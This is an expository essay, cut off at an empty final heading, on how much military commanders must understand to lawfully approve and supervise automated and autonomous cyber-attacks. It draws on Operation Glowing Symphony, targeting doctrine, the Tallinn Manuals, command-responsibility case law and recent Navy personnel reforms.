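# What Military Commanders Need to Know to Supervise Automated and Autonomous Cyber-Attacks

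## How a cyber-attack is prepared and what the commander decides

A cyber operation is any use of computer code or network access to achieve a military aim, whether through spying, defence or attack. Under the law of armed conflict, a cyber-attack is a cyber operation that the attacker can reasonably expect to injure people or damage objects. Lawyers dispute whether a system that merely stops working has been damaged. The legal rules on attacks apply to a cyber-attack as they do to a bombing, and the commander who approves it is responsible for its effects.

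The commander who decides on a cyber-attack often does not understand it. Williams (2014), in *The Joint Force Commander's Guide to Cyberspace Operations*, wrote that senior officers share enough experience of ships, aircraft and ground units to skip the background in meetings and go straight to the decision. They try to do the same with cyber operations, where they lack that experience, and the result can be "de facto decisionmaking by the people who prepared the brief". Williams, who had worked on the problem at US Cyber Command, the headquarters for American military cyber operations, thought commanders had to learn some new concepts but did not need a computer science degree.

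NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019) describes the same moment from an operator's side. Neil, who gave only his first name, recalled superiors who wanted to look him in the eye and ask whether his operation would work. "Every time, I had to say yes, no matter what I thought," he said. Because he would have said yes in any case, his superiors could not learn the odds of success from his answer.

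### One operation, step by step

Neil's operation was Glowing Symphony, which Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, launched in late 2016 against the media network of the armed group ISIS. The public knows more about it than about most such operations because participants talked to NPR, and journalists and researchers obtained planning papers under freedom-of-information law. Martelle (2018) put those papers in order in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. The operators deleted files and locked people out of accounts, so on the stricter reading of "damage" the operation was not legally an attack. The planners still coordinated its effects much as they would artillery or air strikes.

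**Choosing the target.** In *Fighting Power, Targeting and Cyber Operations*, Ducheine and van Haaster (2014) described the usual six-phase targeting cycle, which starts with the commander and settles objectives and rules of engagement before any target or weapon is chosen. They argued that it can accommodate cyber targets. In Glowing Symphony, the idea started with Neil, a Marine reservist who had traced ISIS uploads for months when he noticed that the group ran its worldwide distribution through just ten core accounts and servers. He drew the pattern on a whiteboard for his leaders at the NSA, who then had to decide, based on his analysis, whether the aim was worth pursuing and on what scale. General Edward Cardon, the first commander of the task force, said that young operators in many respects understood what was possible better than commanding officers did.

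**Gaining access.** Access is the ability to reach a system and act inside it. An attacker usually gets it through a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software, its settings or its users' habits. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the weakness, and the payload produces the intended effect. The task force got in early on with a phishing email, a message that tempts its reader to click. Operators do this work in coordination with the intelligence agencies, and the commander mostly receives requests for authority and time. The 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-12*, the US military's manual on cyber operations, warns that developing access "can often take significant time", and DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) reports the same wording in the revised edition. A commander who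 wants the option of an attack next year may have to commit people to it now, before anyone can say what the attack would do.

**Mapping the network.** Once inside, the operators opened back doors, searched for passwords and encryption keys, and worked out how the servers fitted together. The map supported Neil's theory of the ten nodes, but it also showed that the nodes sat on servers around the world, next to civilian material. Senior officials and members of Congress wanted to know whether the task force could hit only the ISIS files. The task force spent months on small missions to show that it could, including on servers that also held data as vital as hospital records. A person with no technical training could weigh this evidence, because they didn't need to understand the method to see whether the neighbouring files had survived.

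**Building or selecting the tool.** Developers design a cyber tool around assumptions about its target, which may be as broad as the type of operating system or as narrow as the software version or hardware serial number. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the developer to document these assumptions, and they treat each one that intelligence cannot confirm as added risk. Planners then use technical test results to match the tool to the target. The commander should therefore receive a short list of what must be true for the tool to behave as it did in testing, with the unconfirmed items marked, and must decide whether to accept the risk they carry. The commander should also know whether the operators can undo the effect or end it at will. A reversible effect generally carries less risk, but only if the means of reversing it works.

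**Legal and intelligence review.** Lawyers test the plan against three rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and other lawful military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take the steps practicable in the circumstances to spare civilians, such as rechecking the target or choosing a less harmful method. American staffs also prepare a collateral effects estimate, which shows the commander how much unintended harm to expect. A plan can pass that estimate and still fail on proportionality, because the estimate is used to apply policy limits, while the law requires a separate weighing of civilian harm against military advantage.

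Intelligence staff meanwhile estimate how much intelligence the attack would sacrifice, since disabling a server also ends any spying through it. For Glowing Symphony, the planners compared several courses of action. The lawyers objected to none of them, and the staff recommended the second. Other agencies did object, and Cyber Command reported in its review of the first thirty days that answering them had taken time and had kept part of the operation from running as designed. Lawyers can advise on the harm and intelligence staff on the lost intelligence, but the commander decides whether the military gain justifies both.

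**Approval.** The briefings for Glowing Symphony went up to the president. Martelle dates the authorising order to 8 November 2016 and the detailed operation order to the next day. FAS's *U.S. Military Given Secret “Execute Order” on Cyber Operations* (2014) quotes American planning doctrine, under which only the president or the defence secretary can authorise the order that starts a planned operation. FAS's *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* describes an older edition of the cyber manual, which called for "national level approval" of offensive cyber operations. In 2018 Congress cleared the way for the defence secretary to authorise some cyber-attacks without going to the White House. The person who approves an attack may therefore be a politician, several briefings removed from anyone who has seen the target network.

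**Execution.** At this stage a commander mainly decides whether to continue. On the night, Neil gave the word "Fire" from a raised bay behind four teams of operators, analysts and linguists. Very little happened for six minutes because the connection was slow. The teams then began taking over accounts, until one required the answer to a security question, the name of the user's pet. Neil thought this would block the next twenty or thirty targets. An analyst who had been watching the account's owner for a year called out "1-2-5-7", the answer the man used for everything, and it worked. General Paul Nakasone, who headed the task force by then, was present, but his rank was no help with the security question. He remembered watching targets come down and judging the rest by the mood of the operators, saying "you can just sense it from being in the atmosphere". The mission checklist required an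 update to Cyber Command every six hours, except when there was internal disagreement, a change in the mission's parameters or a call from elsewhere in the military to stop.

**Assessment.** Planners distinguish measures of performance, which record whether the force did what it set out to do, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether the enemy's behaviour changed. Performance was easy to follow in Glowing Symphony because staff crossed numbers off a large sheet on the wall. Effectiveness was harder to judge. People who had seen the internal reports told NPR that most of the media servers were still down six months later. Martelle also cites a study of Twitter in which English-language extremist activity rose and fell in cycles until November 2016, then dropped and did not recover. But ground forces were driving ISIS out of most of Syria and Iraq over the same period, and outsiders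 cannot separate the effects of that campaign from those of the cyber operation. Cyber Command extended the operation in July 2017.

### How an air strike differs

A commander can approve an air strike without knowing the chemistry of explosives. Decades of tests and combat records have produced tables of the likely damage from a particular bomb with a particular fuse against a particular kind of building, and staffs use them to estimate who nearby is at risk. Commanders can rely on these tables because a bomb behaves in much the same way against one concrete building as against another. But a cyber tool made for one version of a program may not work on the next, and its effects can spread through links "that were not evident to the planner", as the Joint Chiefs of Staff put it. Ducheine and van Haaster thought in 2014 that weighing civilian harm against military advantage in cyberspace would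 need research and training "before it is usable at all".

After an air strike, an aircraft or satellite can usually photograph the damage. Some cyber-attacks allow a similar check, and the American manual gives the example of an attack on electric power, where observers can look to see whether the lights are out. This check does not show what caused the outage, however. Caracas went dark during the American raid of 3 January 2026, which captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported President Trump's remark that the lights were off "due to a certain expertise we have", and former officials saw signs of a military cyber operation. But CyberScoop reported visible physical damage to at least three substations, which experts said could account for the outages without a cyber-attack. The grid was also already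 in poor condition, and *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most experts blamed a large blackout in 2019 on decay. American commanders may well know from other evidence what caused the 2026 blackout.

The harm to civilians in Caracas also depended on whether hospitals had backup power, which studying the code would not reveal. Years of blackouts had led many hospitals to install generators, according to the Latin Times. An intelligence analyst who follows Venezuela might know this, but a software specialist has no particular reason to.

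Cyber-attacks do have an advantage over bombs, because their effects can be easier to reverse. A pilot who bombs the wrong building cannot undo the damage, but many cyber effects are not permanent, and a victim with good backups can often restore what the attacker erased.

### Automation, autonomy and human control

In Glowing Symphony, people did the work at keyboards while others watched their screens. Software can do much of this work. "Automated" and "autonomous" describe different aspects of such software, though writers often use them interchangeably. Automated software follows fixed rules that someone wrote beforehand to determine its next step. An autonomous cyber capability carries out tasks through networks without human control in real time, whether it uses fixed rules or AI.

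Stuxnet, the malware that reached Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009, was both automated and autonomous. It spread through the plant's network unaided, looked for a particular piece of Siemens control software, and changed the centrifuges' settings when it found it. An expert with the code could in principle have predicted what it would do under given conditions, but not which conditions it would meet. An AI agent, which is an AI model with tools and a goal, is harder to predict even under given conditions, because it chooses its own steps rather than following ones written in advance.

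A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, the software waits for someone's approval before it attacks. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the individual attack or can intervene once the software is running. Defenders of American military networks already use responses that commanders authorise in advance and that particular triggers can set off automatically. These terms don't measure how much the human understands, so a general who approves each step on the strength of a confident briefing still counts as fully in the loop.

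The phrase "meaningful human control" was an attempt to deal with that gap in a debate about physical weapons that select their own targets. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought it into circulation in 2013 and called for such control "over individual attacks". *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 for delegates to United Nations talks, traces the demand to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, with no real understanding of the situation, does not have meaningful control of the weapon. Roff and Moyes concede that "meaningful" is mainly a placeholder for content that governments have yet to agree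 on. They propose requiring predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the setting, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from existing law. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), treats that law as already requiring human assessments specific to the context.

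It is unclear who "the user" of a cyber-attack is. If it is the commander, the demand for accurate information about the weapon suggests that commanders need enough technical skill to check for themselves how it works and what it is likely to do. But Roff and Moyes accept that different people may act at different points in the process, so a commander could instead rely on an expert team of operators, analysts, intelligence staff, lawyers and planners, and know only enough to question them and recognise a poor answer. The third option is to rely mainly on limits that the force builds into the software before launch. These limits set which systems it may touch, how far it may spread and when it must stop, so that the harm stays small even if the commander has misunderstood the code.

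## What the law requires a commander to know

No treaty states how much a commander must know about computers. The law of armed conflict imposes duties on the people who plan and approve attacks, and a commander needs to know enough to carry out those duties. Those who want technically skilled commanders and those who prefer to rely on expert teams cite the same few passages, which are consistent with both views.

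### The duty to take care

The rule of precautions comes mainly from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and it gives more specific duties to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch a disproportionate attack. If it later becomes clear that the attack would break the rules on distinction or proportionality, they must cancel or suspend it. Feasibility depends on both military and humanitarian considerations.

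Article 57 does not mention expertise. It also does not single out the commander, because an operator with the power to stop an attack is also deciding upon it at that moment.

The best-known attempt to apply these rules to computers is the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), written by a group made up mainly of lawyers, with two technical experts. Its commentary on constant care (Rule 52) says that cyber operations are complex and very likely to affect civilian systems, and that the people who approve them have a "sometimes limited understanding of their nature and effects". It concludes that mission planners "should, where feasible, have technical experts available" to help judge whether the precautions are appropriate.

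This passage supports the expert team, but only weakly. The group knew that some approvers understood little, and it responded by recommending technical help in the planning room. It did not propose disqualifying those approvers. However, "should" makes the recommendation only advice, and "where feasible" lets a force go without the help. The help also goes to the planners, so it may reach the commander only through the brief they write. Williams had warned that the people who write such briefs can end up making the decision.

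The second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), renumbered the duty of constant care as Rule 114. It interprets the duty as calling for awareness of the situation through every phase of an operation. Both editions give only the opinions of the experts who wrote them and do not bind any government.

Some of the Tallinn experts' examples from 2013 indicate what a commander must be able to follow. Attackers may need to map a network to predict the effects on civilians, but mapping may not be feasible if it would reveal the planned attack. A decision-maker who cannot get reliable information about a target system must limit the attack to the parts that have been verified, and may have to call it off. In another example, an attacker who hides malware on a thumb drive to get it into a closed military network has to consider whether the drive's owner will also plug it into a computer with links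 to civilian networks. A commander can raise that question without being able to write malware, but to recognise a poor answer, the commander must understand that people can carry files in and out of a "closed" network on a drive.

A stricter reading treats the duty of care as one of due diligence, which requires a state to make every effort to prevent harm but not to guarantee success. On this reading, commanders who use autonomous cyber capabilities need the technical expertise to understand the intelligence on the target and judge whether the precautions are adequate. If they lack that expertise, they must at least have experts available. The state must train its commanders and provide them with technical and legal advisers. Where possible, it should also supplement what its software finds in a network with intelligence from outside cyberspace, which a software specialist may be unable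 to collect.

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders at the appropriate level. The commander still makes the decision and does not need the adviser's approval. The drafters evidently accepted that commanders would be accountable for complying with a body of law that many of them could not master alone, and supporters of expert teams can treat this as a model for technical advice. But no article of the Protocol requires states to provide technical advisers. One could infer that the drafters expected commanders to understand their own weapons, a fairly safe assumption in 1977 for weapons such as artillery.

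### The reasonable commander

Judges must assess an attack by what the attacker could reasonably have known at the time, not with hindsight. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces around Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) said that whether an attack was proportionate depends on whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it similarly declared that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. Austria, Belgium, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Spain made similar statements.

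A commander may need technical understanding to make reasonable use of information. Suppose a test report lists the software versions on which a tool behaved as intended, and an intelligence report lists a different version for the target. A commander who receives both reports has the information needed to spot the mismatch, but may not realise that it matters.

The Tallinn experts came closest to dealing with this in their commentary on Rule 24, on commanders' criminal responsibility. They wrote that commanders "cannot be expected to have a deep knowledge of cyber operations" and may rely "to some extent" on what their subordinates know. Commanders must still take appropriate steps to find out what their units are doing, understand those operations and their consequences, and exercise control over them. A "wilful or negligent failure to acquire an understanding" never justifies a lack of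 knowledge. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) quotes the same warning from the 2017 edition, where it appears under Rule 85, and concludes that commanders cannot use a lack of technological expertise as an excuse.

A commander does not have to be able to examine the code, but may not leave the whole subject to the staff. How much the commander needs to know depends on the standard of the reasonable commander, which the Tallinn Manual describes as someone at a comparable level of command in a similar operational context. An infantry general who calls on a cyber unit once in a campaign would presumably need to know less than the officer who runs that unit.

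If commanders are measured against their peers, and most generals know very little about cyber operations, a general who knows very little may look reasonable. To prevent this, the Tallinn experts set a minimum that applies in all cases, requiring the commander to know enough to act reasonably to identify, prevent or stop war crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias add that a reasonable commander keeps up with new technology. If so, the standard should rise as armed forces train their officers better, and a commander today may have to know more than one did in 2013.

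Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer writing about autonomous weapons in general, argues in *Command Responsibility* that commanders must understand a weapon's capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces. They need to know how reliably it recognises military targets and how often, in tests, it mistook civilian objects for military ones. A commander can use an error rate without knowing how the software produces it, as long as the test conditions resemble those at the target. With a cyber tool, the commander may need a specialist to judge whether they do.

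### When a commander's own order is a crime

A state is responsible if its forces break the rules on attacks, but the commander who gave the order has not necessarily committed a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Its crime of attacking civilians applies to someone who deliberately attacks a target he or she knows to be civilian. Its crime of disproportionate attack requires knowledge that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive.

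*Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) examines when soldiers who use such software are criminally responsible. A soldier who deploys it knowing that it will attack civilians, and wanting it to, can be guilty, while one who has no reason to doubt that it will comply with the law is not to blame if it does not. A soldier who has some reason for doubt but deploys it anyway is negligent or reckless, and the statute's crimes of attacking civilian targets do not readily cover negligence or recklessness. Jain finds the same gap when a human carries out the attack after relying on software to identify the target or estimate the collateral damage.

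The gap weakens a commander's incentive to learn how a cyber tool works. A commander who understands the tool well enough to see that it will spread to a hospital has the knowledge the statute requires, while one who never understood it may be able to say truthfully that he or she did not know.

Judges can limit this effect by inferring a person's state of mind from the circumstances. On 5 February 1994 a shell hit the Markale market in Sarajevo. In the Galić trial, the ICTY judges concluded from expert evidence that it had come from Bosnian Serb territory and that the market was the target. Because there were no military targets nearby, they found that the attackers had intentionally or recklessly made civilians the object of attack. The ICC's rules also allow judges to infer intent and knowledge from the facts. A commander who attacked a network with no military users would probably have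 trouble persuading judges that it was a mistake. But soldiers and civilians share much of the world's computer infrastructure. On a shared network, an honest technical error is often a plausible explanation, and the ICC cannot convict if that explanation leaves reasonable doubt.

For the cases that remain, Jain would hold responsible the state or armed group that carried out the attack. This keeps the law enforceable without broadening the criminal rules, but a careless commander may face no criminal penalty.

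### When a commander answers for subordinates

Command responsibility covers some of the negligence that the ordinary crimes leave out. After the Second World War, an American military commission held General Tomoyuki Yamashita responsible for atrocities by Japanese troops whom he had failed to control, and it treated the nature of the crimes as initial evidence that he knew of them. Some lawyers criticised the decision because he was so far from the troops, but the principle survived. Article 28 of the Rome Statute now requires that the commander had control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to act. It also requires a causal link between the crimes and the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

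Effective control means the actual ability to prevent or punish crimes. Courts presume that a commander with formal rank has it, but the defence can rebut that presumption. The International Criminal Court judges who tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader later acquitted on appeal, listed signs of effective control. These included the power to give orders, evidence that troops followed them, and the ability to discipline, replace or withdraw people.

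International courts have used two standards for what a commander must know. The ICTY asked whether the commander "had reason to know", which requires that some information was available to put the commander on notice. The Rome Statute's standard is "should have known", which ICC judges, in an early decision in the Bemba case, took to mean that commanders have an active duty to find out what their troops are doing, even if no warning has reached them. A commander whose staff never sends warnings could therefore be liable under the ICC's standard but not under the ICTY's.

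Lawyers disagree about which standard applies outside the Rome Statute. The Tallinn experts wrote "should have known" into Rule 24 and described the rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that the ICTY and similar tribunals instead found that customary law requires the commander to have had some notice. The disagreement matters for commanders from countries that have not joined the ICC, such as the United States.

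The Rome Statute sets a less strict standard for civilian superiors than for military commanders. Civilian superiors are liable if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A defence minister who approves a cyber-attack could therefore have a weaker duty to ask questions than the general who recommended it, unless a court finds that the minister was effectively acting as a military commander.

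The commander has a duty to take necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power. Before a crime, these include training the troops, giving specific orders and postponing an operation. Afterwards, the commander must punish the offenders or report them to someone who can.

These requirements apply only when a subordinate commits or is about to commit a crime. An operator who damages a civilian network through an honest mistake has usually not committed a war crime, because he or she lacked the intent. In that case, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for, however little the commander understood.

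### Treating software as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias propose extending command responsibility to autonomous cyber weapons by treating the weapon as the subordinate. They acknowledge that the doctrine developed around relationships between humans. But they argue that soldiers also make their own decisions, and remain subordinates because they act within an organised system of command. An autonomous cyber weapon also operates within such a system, because its commander can give it instructions, change them, monitor what it does and withdraw it, although only by technical means.

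Software is not a subordinate in the ordinary sense, because nobody can court-martial it and it cannot knowingly disobey. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the duty to repress crimes can still apply, since it is broad enough to include patching a defect or taking the weapon out of use. They also distinguish unexpected behaviour from disobedience, because the weapon is still carrying out its order but has processed the information differently. Only a "rogue" weapon, which pursues a goal outside the framework the commander set, falls outside the commander's responsibility.

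A more serious problem is that the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and a program has none. To convict the commander, a court would have to accept that software can commit the outward part of a crime and that this is enough. The comparison with soldiers is a good reason for commanders to supervise autonomous weapons as closely as they supervise people, but it is a less convincing basis for convicting them.

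If a court did accept the comparison, it would first ask whether the commander had control of the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander has effective control if, for example, the programming restricts the weapon to particular targets for a limited period and the commander can watch it in real time and shut it down. Control becomes doubtful if the weapon chooses targets too quickly for anyone to intervene, sends back more data than anyone can absorb, or works inside a closed network, as Stuxnet did.

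This could allow commanders to escape liability by launching weapons they cannot control. Buchan and Tsagourias respond that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon in an environment where they cannot control it, cannot reliably predict its behaviour, or have not tested it. But that response concerns what the commander should have known, and a court considers knowledge only after it has found that the commander had control. The response works best if the court looks at the control the commander had before launch, when they could still change the programming or decide not to use the weapon.

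It is easy to establish that a commander knew of an attack on a civilian network if the weapon reported the target beforehand and the commander let the attack proceed. It is harder if the reports are unintelligible or the strike follows within nanoseconds. Buchan and Tsagourias expect commanders to examine the weapon's reports rather than simply trust them, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Commanders should also take notice if the weapon misidentified a civilian network as military in an exercise, or if a security company has published a defect in it. A commander could be at fault for not installing an available update that would help the weapon distinguish civilian networks from military ones. Automatic updates are also risky unless the commander restricts what they may change.

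To meet the duty to act, the commander must ensure before launch that specialists have tested the weapon, and must have been trained in its use. Buchan and Tsagourias ask that the commander have a "sufficiently sound understanding of the weapon" to be confident that it will act lawfully, and be able to intervene if required. They do not expect the commander to check every line of code or foresee everything the weapon might do. A commander could acquire much of this working knowledge from a good team. If the weapon is about to commit a crime inside a closed network that the commander cannot reach, the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is there.

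Buchan and Tsagourias would rarely treat programmers within the chain of command as commanders, because these programmers write and update the code but do not choose the targets or decide when to launch. Their involvement would rarely relieve the commander of responsibility either. In exceptional circumstances, a programmer outside the chain could share command with the officer in charge. This might happen if the programmer fixed the scenarios in which the weapon acts, while the officer decided only when and how to use it and accepted the programming without question. Both could then be liable, because the officer's complete trust would help to make the programmer responsible but would not protect the officer. Manufacturers, ordinary developers and the officials who cleared the weapon for military use would remain outside the doctrine of command responsibility, although other laws might apply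 to them.

### What governments have said about users

Governments have asked for more understanding in political statements than in treaties. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. In it, the endorsing states say that both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make judgements that fit the context and are less prone to automation bias.

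Commanders cannot look to the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons for the standard that applies to a cyber-attack, because the 2012 and 2023 versions both exclude cyberspace capabilities. For the weapons it does cover, Miller reports that the policy requires senior leaders to provide adequate training and information so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats prefer this wording to "meaningful human control", which they consider ambiguous.

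A treaty on autonomous weapons could settle some of these questions. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported that the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding.

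The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without settling that point. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The ICRC regretted that the countries had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

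The experts' drafts had touched on how well people can understand such weapons. Early in 2026, Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that some participants wanted to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability to the text. Such language would affect what a commander knows mainly by changing how the weapon is designed, because training cannot teach a commander to foresee what an unpredictable system will do.

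The delegates' November announcements do not settle whether an instrument would cover cyber-attacks. The talks concern "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which Anews describes as weapons that attack on the basis of sensor data and predefined target characteristics. That description could fit some malware, but it fits drones and missiles better. In 2021 Jain saw an emerging consensus that autonomous weapons require meaningful human control, with defensive cyber capabilities as the one exception. For now, a commander who approves a cyber-attack has to apply the existing rules.

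### When an adviser is wrong

Suppose a colonel wants to disable the fuel pumps at an enemy air base. A technical adviser tells her that the pumps' control network is isolated and that the tool will affect nothing else. But a maintenance company has connected the network to the generators of a nearby hospital, so the tool shuts them down and patients die.

If the colonel had good grounds to trust the adviser, she is not liable. Suppose his earlier work was sound, and when she asked how he knew the network was isolated, he showed her a recent map and test results, and nothing else she knew contradicted them. A reasonably well-informed person in her position would not have expected the deaths. Buchan and Tsagourias likewise conclude that a commander whose assessment was reasonable but wrong is not guilty under command responsibility.

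The answer changes if the map showed an unexplained outside connection that the colonel noticed but did not ask about. Miller writes that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and cannot unreasonably rely on assurances that they should have known were unreliable. The colonel has probably failed to take feasible precautions, because she could have asked about the connection or limited the attack to pumps that did not share it. Her state would be responsible for the breach. She may still not be criminally liable, because she suspected a problem but did not know that the tool would reach a hospital. That puts her close to the reckless soldier whom Jain finds hard to convict at the ICC. A prosecutor could not rely on command responsibility either, because the adviser's honest mistake is not a war crime.

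Suppose the adviser knew about the hospital and hid the connection because he wanted the attack to go ahead. He may have committed a war crime, which would raise the question of whether the colonel is responsible for a subordinate's crime. If she received no warning and asked no questions, the two standards of knowledge could lead to different verdicts. She had no "reason to know" in the ICTY's sense, but under the Rome Statute a prosecutor could argue that she should have known, because any competent commander would have asked what else was connected to the network. If she replied that the adviser would have lied, the prosecutor would have to show that reasonable checks, such as asking a second analyst, would have exposed him.

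Miller thinks that if a higher headquarters tested the tool and passed down a wrong estimate of its reliability, the commander there may face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly on what the tool could do. The colonel could still be liable if she should have known the tool's limits herself.

A commander can less easily claim ignorance once the attack is under way. An operator who sees hospital equipment going offline must tell the colonel as soon as possible. If the attack is going to cause excessive harm and he is in a position to stop it, he must do so himself. If the colonel hears the report and lets the tool continue, she can no longer say that she did not know. She must also have the incident investigated afterwards.

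Miller quotes Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the US Army on the law of war: "It all comes down to whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable." In Meier's view, a first accident may not break the law, but a commander who does nothing to prevent a repeat will struggle to call it unforeseeable. With cyber tools, people may disagree about what counts as a repeat. If the colonel uses a revised version of the tool against a different network and it again spreads to a hospital, her lawyer could argue that this was a new fault. The judges would need technical evidence to decide whether it was, and the colonel would need such evidence before she approved the second attack.

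## The case for commanders with specialist knowledge

Supporters of specialist knowledge want commanders with the skill to examine technical evidence themselves before approving an attack, rather than having to ask someone else for it. They usually argue that cyber units should be treated like other specialist units. No air force, they say, would give a fighter squadron to an officer who had never flown, and no commando unit would accept a leader who had never served in one.

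### The comparison with pilots and special forces

A 2023 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, develops the comparison by imagining an infantry officer who has studied fire, manoeuvre and cover in a classroom but has never held a rifle. Marines would have little confidence in this officer, who would not understand how engaging a target at 50 metres differs from engaging one at 500. According to the article, the American military puts many new cyber leaders in the same position.

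The article then compares cyber operators with pilots, whose work is more technical. A pilot on a combat mission is often alone and controls every system on the aircraft. A cyber operator must likewise manage the tools, the state of the target, the attack infrastructure and the mission's aims at once. Both train for months before they qualify. But most military pilots are officers, while only a handful of cyber operators are. A good pilot can rise to command a squadron and later a carrier's air wing. The Air Force let officers qualify as cyber operators but offered them no clear path to command. Most other services discouraged officers from doing the work, and the Navy had until very recently all but denied them the training. As a result, Navy officers from the mission commander upwards depended almost entirely on enlisted and civilian operators and analysts.

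The article proposes training cyber commanders on the model of special forces. Like cyber teams, special forces are small, selected teams that need very detailed intelligence about a target and rehearse before they act. Officers and enlisted members of the SEALs, the Navy's special operations force, go through nearly the same training. The officers then serve two or three tours with their teams before moving to senior posts away from direct combat. Only SEALs lead SEALs, and the article proposes the same rule for cyber units that carry out attacks. Future commanders of these units would qualify as operators and stay in cyber operations instead of moving on every two or three years, and the services would stop penalising them for staying. Advanced technical degrees and senior operator certificates would become normal.

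According to the article, this experience should help commanders tell good advice from bad. It says inexperience causes excessive caution, excessive risk-taking, paralysis, poor staffing and a failure to use technical options that would have met the objective. These effects are all plausible, but the list includes opposite errors, so almost any bad decision by a non-technical officer would seem to confirm the claim.

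The comparison with pilots is also imperfect. The operators in Glowing Symphony relied on the analysts beside them, so no single person was in the pilot's position.

The Navy does not apply the pilots' rule to its ships either. The officers who command them are generalists, who may run the engines on a minehunter and later head a department on a cruiser. In *SWO Specialization*, Dinglasan, a Navy lieutenant commander, criticises this system. He cites the ship collisions of 2017 and a friendly-fire incident in the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in 2024 as signs of poor proficiency. He also warns that a destroyer captain may know little about Aegis, the ship's main combat system. In a 2021 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, 67% of these generalist officers thought some specialisation was necessary. Even so, a generalist captain has spent years working on ships, whereas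 the cyber leaders described in the *Proceedings* article had no comparable experience of networks.

### What the Navy has changed

The Navy has since expanded career paths for cyber specialists. In June 2023 it created an enlisted job category and an officer category for cyber work (Correll, 2023, *Navy crafts new cyber rating, designator to streamline roles*). Most of the posts were ashore, in staff, leadership and teaching jobs. In December 2024 the Navy secretary changed the regulations to open more commands to information warfare officers, a community that includes cyber, intelligence and communications specialists (Wentling, 2024, *Navy information warfare officers can now take command at sea*).

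More reforms followed in 2025 and 2026. Reiffen, in *New Organization, New Rules*, describes a new "Information Warfare Line" designation in December 2025 and a reorganisation of the community's Pentagon staff in May 2026. He hopes these changes will help the community join the Navy's elite fighting communities. In June 2026 the Navy began to offer civilian experts in cyber operations and software engineering direct commissions as reserve officers. The next month it changed the title of its "information professionals" to "communications systems warfare officers", according to Ceder (2026), in *Navy changes title for sailors working in cybersecurity to reflect ‘warfighting’ ethos*. In November the Navy set up a community of cyber warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted sailors and commissioned officers, through a notice titled *Strategic Realignment and Creation of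 the Cyber Technician Chief Warrant Officer Community* (U.S. Navy, 2026).

These changes address the complaint that officers had no future in the field, but they don't all produce commanders with specialist knowledge. The new job title doesn't change what anyone knows. A civilian engineer with a direct commission may have excellent technical skills but no experience of military operations. Warrant officers usually serve as technical experts who advise the commander.

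### Why technical skill had low status

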